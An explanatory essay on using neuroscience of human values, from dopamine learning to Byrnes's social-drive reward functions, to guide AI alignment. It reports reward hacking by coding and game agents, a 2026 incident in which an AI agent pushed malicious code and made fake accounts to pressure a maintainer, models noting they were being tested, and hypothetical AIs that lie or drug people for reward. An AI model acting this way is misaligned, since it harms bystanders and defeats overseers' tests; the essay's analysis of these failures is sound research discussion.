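# Milan Cvitkovic on using the neuroscience of human values to guide AI alignment

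## Background: Cvitkovic, the alignment problem and how brains learn from reward

Milan Cvitkovic argues that people trying to make AI safe need to understand the human brain far better, because it is the closest thing anyone has to a learning system that acquires human values.

Cvitkovic builds brain technology for a living. He was founder and chief executive of Integral Neurotechnologies when he spoke at LabWeek22, a technology gathering in Lisbon in 2022. The transcript of that talk, Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*, is a good short introduction to his views. He appears to still be at the company, since the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, listed him as its cofounder in June 2026 on the profile page *Milan Cvitkovic*.

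A neurotechnology is any tool that directly observes or changes the state of a nervous system from outside. This definition closely follows the one in EA Forum's *Neurotechnology*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It includes caffeine and antidepressants as well as brain scanners. Cvitkovic doesn't count meditation or hypnosis, although he thinks developers can learn from their effects. The more familiar term "brain-computer interface", meaning a device that links a nervous system to a computer, is slightly narrower, and he treats the two as nearly synonymous.

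Some of these tools only measure brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltage changes, usually through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast, but it registers the summed activity of large groups of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can cover the whole brain, but it tracks blood oxygen, which changes over half a second to a second, much more slowly than the neurons' electrical signals. Electrodes small enough to record single neurons are both fast and precise, but surgeons have to place them inside the skull. Other tools can change brain activity. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen region, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. In the talk that Protocol Labs published, Cvitkovic gave a figure of around 150,000 implants a year.

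He makes his case about AI mainly in two works. The first is a long report, *Cause Area: Differential Neurotechnology Development*, which the EA Forum dates to 10 August 2022. "Differential" development means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before any others, and his reasons for it include AI safety, treating disease and relieving suffering. The second is an essay, *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, which was online by May 2024 and focuses on AI. Between the two, other people took up the subject, and some of them met at a workshop in January 2023. The organisers' write-up, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, reviews what neurotechnology might contribute to solving the alignment problem.

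### How developers train present AI models

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. The way developers make a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, helps explain why this takes special effort.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network, a mathematical function with a billion or more adjustable numbers, to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that did come next. A probability of 25% gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

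Nothing in that process requires the model to be honest or kind. The training text contains both good medical advice and scams, and a good predictor must be able to continue either.

So a second stage follows, reinforcement learning, which is training in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. (More generally, a reward function is any rule that scores what a learning system does or experiences, and so shapes what it learns to do.)

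The score can come from people. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer trains another network, the reward model, to predict their picks. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)), where rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73%. Once the reward model predicts well enough, it can score millions of answers that no human reads.

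For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic scores instead, such as whether the final answer is correct or whether the code passes a set of tests. Many methods compare each score with an average. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and a model passes on six of eight attempts at a programming problem, for an average of 0.75. In the simplest version, each pass counts as +0.25 and each fail as −0.75, so training pushes the model away from what it did in each failed attempt more strongly than it pushes it towards what it did in each successful one.

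### Why a score is only a stand-in

A programmer wants software that works, but the tests only check a list of cases. A model can write a program that recognises those cases and prints the expected outputs, so that it passes every test but is useless. Coding models have done this. Human raters are fallible too, because they pick whichever answer looks better in the time they have. A reward model that imitates them will learn their weakness for confidence and flattery as well as their preference for true answers.

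In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the player earns points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the agent to race, but it found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track while doing this, but it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

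One could fix that game by giving reward for finishing the race. It is much less clear how to fix a reward function meant to capture something like "be useful to people and don't hurt anyone", since nobody has a formula for that. Such a formula would have to capture human values, meaning what people care about and act on, including their moral and social concerns. Whether human values are one well-defined thing is disputed, since people disagree with each other and many change their minds about what they want.

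Even a correct reward function only shapes what a system learns and doesn't determine what it will go on to pursue. Training favours whatever behaviour scored well, and more than one goal can lead to the same behaviour. Researchers showed this with another video game, CoinRun, in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran competently past it to the right-hand end. The reward function was correct, but the agent had learned to go right, which earned exactly as much reward during training as getting the coin.

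### How brains learn from reward

Animals also repeat what has paid off, and psychologists have a compact rule for how their expectations change along the way. Write V for the reward an animal expects, r for the reward it actually gets, and α (alpha) for the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one experience counts. After each experience,

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means "becomes". The quantity in brackets, r − V, is the prediction error: how much better or worse things went than expected.

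Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a squirt of juice. The juice is worth 1, α is 0.5, and the monkey expects nothing at first, so V = 0.

| Trial | Expected before (V) | Reward (r) | Prediction error (r − V) | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The error halves with every squirt, so the monkey learns a lot from the first one and hardly anything from the tenth. When the juice fails to arrive on the fourth trial, the error turns negative and the expectation drops. (The arithmetic is the same as in the programming example above, where the average score of 0.75 played the part of V.)

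The American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of this form in 1972. It explained an odd result known as blocking. If an animal already knows that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter starts switching on a lamp together with the tone, the animal learns almost nothing about the lamp, however many times food follows. The tone already predicts the food, so there is almost no error to learn from.

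Dopamine links the equation to the brain. Certain neurons in the midbrain release this chemical messenger across wide areas of the brain. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues used fine electrodes to record single dopamine neurons in monkeys during tasks much like the one above. An unexpected squirt of juice set off a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the burst followed the signal instead, and the neurons kept firing at their normal rate when the juice came. If the juice did not come, their firing dipped below that rate at about the moment the juice was due.

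The simple rule accounts for the burst that disappears and for the dip. It has nothing to say about the burst at the signal, because it treats each trial as a single moment. Computer scientists had already worked out a version with time in it during the 1980s, for purposes of their own. Leaving out a factor that discounts distant rewards, its error is

error = r + V(next moment) − V(this moment)

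Now suppose the monkey has fully learned that the tone is worth 1. The tone comes without warning, so expectation jumps from 0 to 1 before any juice arrives, and the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If it doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz's group recorded this same pattern, with a burst at the tone, then nothing if the juice came or a dip if it didn't.

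Even with a match like this, dopamine could be following the learning rather than driving it. Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013. They set up a blocking experiment, in which the rats should have learned little about an added cue because they already expected the sugar that followed. When the sugar arrived, the researchers used pulses of light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, which they had genetically modified to respond to light. The rats did learn about the added cue, apparently because the artificial burst of dopamine replaced the missing prediction error. Dopamine also has other roles, including in movement and motivation, and neuroscientists still argue about how much of its activity the equation captures, but few doubt that dopamine plays a large part in learning from reward.

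### Innate drives and learned values

The equation takes the reward r as given. In the monkey example, juice was assumed to be worth 1. Developers decide what counts as reward in an AI system by writing the tests or hiring the raters, while the genome sets an animal's first rewards. An innate drive is a reward or reaction that the genome builds in. For example, newborns like sweet tastes without having learned to, and like them more when hungry. Pain on touching something hot is another innate drive.

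Most of what adults say they care about isn't on that list. No gene specifies money, a football club, or the rule of law. People learn to value these things during their lives, and some of that learning plausibly follows the rule above. A coin, for example, means nothing to a toddler until it has led to sweets a few times. But learned values can also grow strong enough to override innate drives, as when a hunger striker feels hunger and still refuses to eat.

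Some innate drives are social instincts, which make people care about others' feelings and opinions. For example, when a small child brings her father a drawing and he smiles, she is delighted and draws more. Nobody had to teach her to enjoy the smile, though she did have to learn what tends to produce it. Ten years later she may care about drawing well even when nobody is looking. That is a learned value, while her pleasure in her father's approval was there near the start. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes starts from a similar division in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, with large-scale learning algorithms in one part of the brain and innate drives in another.

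In real brains, the drives also all run at once. The child at the table is hungry, wants her father's attention and feels a bit cold, yet she settles on one course of action. Neuroscientists know surprisingly little about how the brain does this. A writer in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter listed the balancing of competing rewards among the aspects of cognition that matter most for AI safety but that researchers have characterised poorly.

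## Cvitkovic's argument that the brain is a working example

In his 2022 report, Cvitkovic described the human brain as perhaps the "closest thing we have" to an optimizer whose goals match what people value. An optimizer is a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective, as the boat-racing agent searched for ways to score points. Most people grow up caring about at least some other people, without anybody writing down a formula for human values. So perhaps developers could make AI safer by imitating some of what the brain does.

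Cvitkovic has two other arguments that don't depend on this one. He thinks brain research could help define what a word like "deceive" should mean when applied to a model, and that brain measurements could give developers better data about what people value. These ideas need quite different things from neuroscience, and they aren't equally convincing.

### Imitating part of a brain

The fullest version of the idea is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. As Cvitkovic notes, it would by definition be aligned with at least one human's values, because it would be a copy of that human. Whether it should be given any power would depend on who was copied.

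Nobody can build a full copy of the brain yet, but Cvitkovic suggests that a partial copy might help. An AI system might be better aligned if it learned by the same kind of algorithm as the brain, an idea Steven Byrnes has developed furthest. Separate circuits may also control exploration and self-preservation, in which case developers could build the first without the second. The result might be a laboratory robot that tries new chemical reactions all day and never resists being switched off. Cvitkovic also mentions hybrid systems, in which circuits in a living person's brain would set the goals. These would probably lose out to pure AI systems in the long run, but could be useful early on.

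A partial copy of the brain might leave out the part that produces concern for others. Some people with psychopathy are intelligent and learn well but are hardly moved by other people's distress. A developer who copied the brain's learning algorithm without whatever makes that distress unpleasant could end up with a similarly indifferent AI. So this argument depends on neuroscientists finding the machinery behind concern for others and showing that it does produce that concern.

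The writer in The Transmitter reasonably argues that developers can copy only the brain's computations that are useful for safety, rather than the whole brain. But they can only choose well if they know what each computation does, and the same writer says researchers poorly understand how people simulate each other's minds in order to cooperate. Even a well-understood mechanism might behave differently in a neural network that learned from text, and much of the dispute over shard theory is about this possibility.

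### Defining deception

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a fridge is in stock when it isn't. If a shop assistant had said this, most people would want to know whether she believed it before calling her a liar. It's much less clear what it would mean for the chatbot to believe it.

Cvitkovic addresses this problem in his later essay, *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, published on his own site and discussed on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. In that discussion, Joseph Emerson summarised the relevant step, which he cited as "Proposition 1 Reason 2". In his summary, we have to define a mental operation known from humans to find out whether a model performs it, and the best way to check the definition is to test it in humans.

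*Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1*, a research proposal that credits many of its ideas to Cvitkovic, shows what such a test could look like. It calls for definitions at the vision scientist David Marr's "algorithmic level", which describe the steps a system goes through without saying whether neurons or computer chips carry them out.

The proposal builds on contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a language model pairs of opposite statements, such as "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals", and recorded the activity inside the network for each. Then they trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn each pattern of activity into a number between 0 and 1. Nobody told the probe which statements were true. Training only pushed it to keep a penalty low:

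penalty = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

Here p₁ is the probe's number for the statement and p₂ is its number for the opposite.

| Number for "cats are mammals" | Number for "cats are not mammals" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The penalty is high if the probe rates both statements as true, and fairly high if it rates each as about equally likely to be true or false. Burns and colleagues found that the resulting probe could tell true statements from false ones, even when the model's own answers were wrong.

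The formula doesn't measure truth, so a low penalty doesn't show that the probe is reading the model's beliefs. The last row has the facts backwards and gets the same low penalty as the first. A probe could also do well by tracking what a typical encyclopedia editor would write, whatever the model believes, if it believes anything.

People provide more evidence to work with. The plan is to look for the same kind of signal in volunteers' brains, using a high-resolution fMRI scanner, and to compare the results with what the volunteers say they believe. Researchers could then ask them to lie or to deliberately think about something else. If the probe stopped working in either case, that would be a good reason not to rely on it to catch a lying model. A success would be weaker evidence, since a probe that picks up beliefs in a brain could still pick up something else in a network. The proposal's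 author worries most that the method only reaches beliefs that people can put into sentences. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, can sometimes act on information that they can't put into words.

Emerson doubts that any of this is necessary. One could define deception by its effects, as systematically causing false beliefs in order to get some result other than the truth. The false beliefs belong to the people who read the model's answers, so the definition doesn't require the model to have beliefs or intentions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one conversation and falsely in another, because something in the second conversation led it to play a character who gives false answers. A test built on human lying might miss this, since the model may not have contradicted any belief of its own. A definition based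 on behaviour would cover it, and the developers could then look for the cause inside the model and change it.

Emerson wasn't sure how convincing he found his own argument, but it seems right about cases like the fridge. The customer has wasted a trip either way, and the shop can fix the chatbot without a theory of belief. The argument is weaker where nobody can check the answers. Suppose a model rates a company's new reactor design as safe, and no engineer there can follow the reasoning. The company can't count the model's false statements, and it would be very useful to know what the model had worked out internally. So definitions tested in humans could help, even though alignment doesn't always depend on them.

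Another reader of the essay thought that Cvitkovic emphasized tools too much. Around 2010, this reader had hoped that neuroscience would help with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought harder. The reader wrote that this would take "theories and insights, not just experiment and data". When someone made a similar complaint about the 2022 report, Cvitkovic replied that computational neuroscience would eventually be useful, but only to the extent that researchers could measure and manipulate the brain well.

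The history of dopamine suggests that both sides have a point. Schultz's recordings would have been much harder to interpret without an equation that computer scientists had worked out for other reasons, and nobody would have known that the equation described anything in a brain without those recordings.

### Measuring what people value

AI developers mostly learn what people want from what they say or choose. Cvitkovic thinks brain imaging could also detect moral judgements that people never express. For example, if a woman on a train silently watches a man shove past someone on crutches, a headset could register her disapproval while her smart glasses record what she was looking at. Imaging might also help separate her judgement from motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to conclude. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*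 treats such uses separately from the better-known ideas of making people smarter or merging them with AI.

For this to work, neuroscientists would need a signal that reliably tracks moral judgement. In 2022 Cvitkovic proposed a forecasting question about when a brain-imaging system will predict a user's yes-or-no moral judgements, before the user gives them, with more than 90% accuracy. This would be a decent test, but only if the moral questions were hard. Almost everybody thinks it's wrong to steal from a blind man, so a program that always answered "wrong" would pass on questions like that without a scanner. The imaging is useful only if it predicts better than a model given only the question and a little information about the person.

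With enough of this data, developers could train models that each stand in for one person's moral judgement. Cvitkovic imagines a "moral parliament" of these models that an advanced AI could consult, since real people would be too slow. He thinks such models might predict an individual's judgements with much less error than the variance between people. Suppose people rate how wrong various acts are from 0 to 10, and their ratings of the same act have a variance of 4. Predicting the average rating for everyone would give an average squared error of 4, so models with an average squared error of 1 would have learned something about the particular people they represent.

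Cvitkovic also wants to measure wellbeing directly, because people are bad at predicting it. He cites data suggesting that people rate moderate depression as about two to four times worse than living with a limp, while those who have had both depression and mobility problems rate it as ten times worse. But this gap was found by asking people with the relevant experience, which is much cheaper than scanning their brains.

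A brain signal is also only a stand-in for what people value, just as points were a stand-in for racing. Someone commenting on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggested using fear or disgust, perhaps detected through the skin by a smartwatch, as a check on AI behaviour that might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI. Researchers could test this with existing devices. But many people feel disgust when they watch surgery, even though they don't want the surgeon to stop. Worse, an AI system rewarded for high wellbeing readings could drug everyone to raise them. Cvitkovic says that such a scheme would have to guard carefully against this.

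### Whose values the brain is aligned with

The brain is an interesting example of alignment only if "aligned" means that people usually come to care about others. Human brains are only partly aligned in that sense, since people favour their own children and groups, and some start wars. If "aligned" meant only that people care about whatever their brains make them care about, every brain, including a murderer's, would be perfectly aligned.

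People also disagree about what is good. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on general-purpose AI agents, argues that nobody can rigorously define a unique set of values for an AI to align with. On this view, a universally aligned AI agent is no more realistic than a universally aligned human being.

Cvitkovic raised much the same doubt in 2022. He wrote that alignment may not be a well-posed task, because "human values" may not be a well-defined concept, and that such values might belong to a collection of minds and even contradict what individuals want. Criminal trials illustrate how this could happen. A murdered man's brother may want revenge and not care to hear the defence, but his society gives the accused a lawyer. One can't find that arrangement by scanning the brother's brain. It came out of centuries of argument, and courts and laws maintain it.

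So studying the brain can't settle whose values developers should use, but it could still show how a learning system comes to care about anyone else at all, which would be valuable to know.

### Knowing that something is harmful and doing it anyway

Language models have been trained on more advice columns and court judgments than any person could read, and they usually answer moral questions sensibly, which raises the question of why alignment researchers would also need to study brains. In the EA Forum discussion *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*, one participant argues that alignment is hard because developers must make a system's thinking "aimable at all", meaning they must get it to pursue any goal they choose, and not because models struggle to understand human values.

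An incident in July 2026 supports this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests deliberately give the agents access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI, no harm resulted.

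The researchers then replayed the scenario, as AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model did not attack less often when they told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. But when they asked it about the attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

More data about human values would probably not have helped, because the model could already give the right answer. This weakens the case for collecting moral judgements from brains, but it makes the brain more interesting as an example. Children learn that hitting hurts, and most also come to feel bad about doing it. If neuroscientists could explain how that happens, developers might learn how to give models something that training on text has not. The brain is an imperfect example, though, because people also often do things they know are wrong.

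There may also be ways to close the gap without neuroscience. In the same replays, newer Claude models attacked less. Their responses also more often included the claim that they were in a test, so it's hard to tell how they would behave elsewhere. This is also a problem for Emerson's suggestion, because a definition based on behaviour covers only the behaviour researchers observe.

### Whether the tools would come in time

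Better knowledge of the brain could also make AI more dangerous. Ideas from neuroscience helped inspire the neural networks behind today's models, and Cvitkovic admits it isn't clear how anyone could be confident in advance that a new finding would help alignment more than it would speed up AI development. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (2026), Michael Bain, Allan McCay and Avinash Singh discuss the idea that data from advanced neurotechnology will lead to better brain models, which AI researchers could use. Brain devices could also give a hostile AI system a new way to influence people. Even a device that only takes measurements could show the system whether its attempts at persuasion were working.

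In 2022 Cvitkovic estimated that, with a concerted effort, technologies then in development could meaningfully benefit AI safety in 10 to 20 years. He based this on how long neurotechnologies usually take to get from preclinical work to a successful demonstration in people. Wide adoption takes about 30 years on average after that first demonstration, but a brain-imaging tool for research needs only a few volunteers. One candidate was ultrasound imaging, since prototypes were already about ten times better than fMRI in sensitivity, spatial resolution and temporal resolution. However, he found almost no projects whose stated goal was to build the safest or most useful neurotechnologies first, so the concerted effort had not yet begun.

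Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives some dates for comparison. The median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, if this happens this century. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047, on the same condition. Cvitkovic's tools would arrive before then. But the median expert also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster's date was 2028. The tools would come too late for systems like that, and the AISI incident has already happened.

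Some people have changed their plans for this reason. AE Studio, a consulting company, used to put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, hoping that people with enhanced abilities would be better at solving problems like alignment. It shifted towards technical alignment work as it came to expect advanced AI sooner.

The participants in the January 2023 workshop had the same worry. Sixteen researchers and specialists spent two hours listing ways in which neurotechnology could help with alignment, and sorted them into six clusters:

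| Cluster | Basic idea |
|---|---|
| Extracting human knowledge | Use brain recordings to give AI information about values that text leaves out |
| Enhancing humans | Make people, including safety researchers, more capable |
| Understanding how humans form values | Find out how it happens and train AI in a similar way |
| Cyborgism | Interleave human and AI thinking |
| Whole brain emulation | Run copies of human minds on computers |
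| Creating a reward signal | Train AI on people's measured reactions |

Small groups then ranked the clusters by how much each would help alignment if it succeeded, how feasible it was and how long it would take. The approaches ranked highest for impact tended to be ranked as the least feasible and the slowest. Cyborgism was an exception, because participants expected it to be slow and difficult without a large benefit to match. The pattern is plausible, but the rankings are weak forecasts because they were quick judgements by a few people about six broad categories.

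The hardware for whole brain emulation could take a long time to develop. In a comment on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, one of the organisers cited an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. The comment gives 2104 as the date for recording a whole human brain, but this looks like a mistake. Going from 10,000 neurons, the comment's optimistic starting point, to 100 billion takes about 23 doublings, or roughly 170 years. Electrodes also kill cells. The Utah array, a common implant, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. The organisers are more hopeful about ultrasound and light.

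Of the six clusters, understanding how humans form values is the closest to Cvitkovic's claim that the brain is a working example. The organisers listed the other five, but not this one, as needing measurements from people's brains during some activity. A researcher can start on it with published neuroscience and no new device, as Byrnes has done.

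## Steven Byrnes: building AI motivation from human social instincts

Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist and took up AI safety as a hobby in about 2019. After writing a few posts about an early language model, he heard a podcast in which the inventor Jeff Hawkins said that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated everywhere. Byrnes taught himself neuroscience to find out what this would mean for AI safety if Hawkins was right, as he explains in Liron Shapira's interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. He now works on the question full-time at the Astera Institute.

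Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Brain-like AGI is Byrnes's term for a possible future version that learns by the same broad algorithms as the human brain. He expects that somebody will build one and will then have to choose its reward function. He looks for a good choice in the innate rewards that make people care about each other.

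### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the clearest short account of this in an article for the magazine Asterisk.

The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. It starts nearly blank, so a newborn gets little use out of it.

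The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome specifies most of it. It runs the reflexes a newborn needs and supplies innate rewards. It also has its own crude senses. One region, the superior colliculus, detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other mostly because their steering subsystems reward different things, while their learning subsystems are built in much the same way. Byrnes guesses that writing out the reward circuits in the human steering subsystem would take tens of thousands of lines of code, far more than the reward function in a typical AI paper.

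He also thinks that every human motive, including the hunger striker's wish for freedom, ultimately comes from an innate drive. If nothing felt good or bad in itself, she would have no more reason to care about freedom than about ironing the creases out of banknotes. He points out that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. This shows that a learner like MuZero needs some reward, but Byrnes needs evidence from real brains to show that people need specifically social rewards, since a child might learn to value company only because it brings food.

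### How a fixed instinct could respond to a learned idea

Suppose a young researcher makes a silly mistake in a talk, in front of a colleague she admires, and feels ashamed. The shame comes partly from her steering subsystem, but nothing in her hypothalamus represents "colleague" or "admire". She learned those ideas, and the genome couldn't specify in advance which neurons would represent them.

Marblestone compares this to the symbol grounding problem, Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how the symbols in a thinking system get connected to what they stand for. Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits in the learning subsystem that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. One predicts how rewarding a thought will be overall, while others might predict goosebumps or crying. Byrnes thinks there could be hundreds or thousands of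 them.

A simplified example uses the prediction-error rule that describes dopamine to show how this could work for shame. A small girl sometimes spills her juice in the kitchen, and her father shouts. His loud voice and angry face set off an innate bad feeling with a strength of 1. On other days she eats there quietly and nothing happens. One of her assessors has two inputs, "someone I look up to saw my mistake" and "I'm in the kitchen". Its prediction is the sum of the active inputs' weights. After each event, those weights change by half the prediction error.

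| Event | Predicted | Actual | Weight of "saw my mistake" afterwards | Weight of "kitchen" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills juice, father shouts | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eats quietly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spills juice, father shouts | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Eats quietly | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |

If this continues, the first weight approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. The assessor learns which input matters, though nobody programmed in what either input means.

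Twenty years later, the researcher's thought that her colleague noticed the mistake activates the first input. The assessor predicts the bad feeling and the steering subsystem produces it, even though nobody shouts at her during her talk. She feels ashamed, and next time she checks her slides. In a real brain, a great many neurons would feed into each assessor, and their meanings would shift as she grew up.

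Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when somebody tickles a baby. Many biologists think laughter evolved to signal that a fight is only play. As the child grows, an assessor learns to predict laughter from more and more abstract mixtures of safety and threat, so that eventually even a joke about a funeral can trigger it.

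### What experiments support

The evidence is strongest for the steering subsystem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and make the animals seek company afterwards. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other neurons in the hypothalamus that combine a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. Marblestone reports that researchers have also found laughter circuits in tickled rats. So rodents seem to have specific innate machinery for social behaviour, and it would be surprising if humans had none.

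Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had built many separate instincts into those regions. It's weaker evidence for Byrnes's theory in particular, because regions that control temperature, thirst and sleep would also need many cell types.

Songbirds are the closest thing to a test of the link between learning and reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to or further from the memorised song. Because the bird had to learn that song, its reward depends on something the genome couldn't have contained. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

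Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This suggests even a small brain can train many predictors separately, as Byrnes's theory requires.

None of these experiments shows a Thought Assessor operating in a person. The songbird compares one sound with another, which is much simpler than recognising that an admired colleague has lost respect for you. Nobody has confirmed that the human assessors are mostly in the extended striatum, where Byrnes expects them, or worked out which innate signals produce shame or friendliness. Marblestone finds the theory persuasive but says its details are far from validated. He thinks testing it properly would take huge brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

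### Sympathy, approval and the drives to leave out

In his latest proposal, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that somebody has discovered how the cortex learns. They have a brain-like AGI in the laboratory, but it lies and cheats to get reward, so they ask him what reward function to write instead. Other groups are perhaps a few months behind them.

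He starts from four human drives, which differ in whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you:

| | How they feel in general | How they feel when thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their pain feels bad | Approval Reward: their liking feels good and their contempt feels bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their pain feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

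The bottom row is the top row with the sign reversed. In its simplest form,

reward = s × f

where f is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 for misery to +1 for delight, and s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Byrnes would probably fix s at a positive value in an AI, so that it could never enjoy anyone's suffering. He isn't worried that an AI without spite would fail to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims would be reason enough. He would also leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst, and he sees no use for love or loneliness.

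Leaving spite out of an AI may be harder than deleting a few lines of code. Byrnes thinks people recognise others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests the AI might need a little spite during training, or some other way of recognising it.

Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful AI. The AI would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, so it might strap everybody to a table and give them heroin. Cvitkovic's proposal to measure wellbeing faced the same problem. Byrnes's safeguard is Approval Reward, which in people develops into pride, respect for what others want, and a wish to be someone who follows the rules. Hardly anyone who cares about being a decent person would drug their neighbours against their will, even to make them happy.

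The two drives have to stay in balance, because sympathy would override everything else if it were too strong and have no effect if it were too weak. Byrnes argues that some range in between should let it influence the AI without taking over, though he admits that he doesn't know the right setting. He's probably right that such a range exists, but that doesn't mean the AI would be safe anywhere in it, or that the balance would hold as the AI became more capable.

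### Two routes to honesty

Byrnes wants the AI to take pride in honesty, and he describes two ways people come to take pride in things. In the "person-first" route, someone picks up a value from people they admire. A boy might become a wine expert because his friends think wine is sophisticated. In the "desire-first" route, the boy first loves the taste of wine, and his pride in knowing about it grows out of that.

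Developers could try the person-first route by making an AI want the approval of an honest engineer. But she would approve of any answer that seemed honest to her, including those that only looked honest. The AI could easily learn to please her, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. Byrnes also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how one comes across.

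He prefers the desire-first route. The developers would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. People who explain things clearly would then excite it, and it would come to admire them. Approval Reward would make it want to be the sort of thinker those people would admire, so it would take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes thinks a second mechanism may contribute, a kind of cross-talk between thoughts about one's own tastes and thoughts about other people's. He once attributed this cross-talk to a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. He now hopes that explanation is wrong, since a clever AI would soon correct the belief.

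The weak step in the argument is from loving the truth to telling it, since a good poker player badly wants to know everyone else's cards but lies about her own. Byrnes's main example is himself. He thinks his love of the truth explains his scrupulous honesty and his urge to share whatever he has figured out. He plans to study the research on personality differences next, looking for innate drives that could explain them. That would be better evidence than his introspection, especially if people who hate being confused turned out to be unusually honest.

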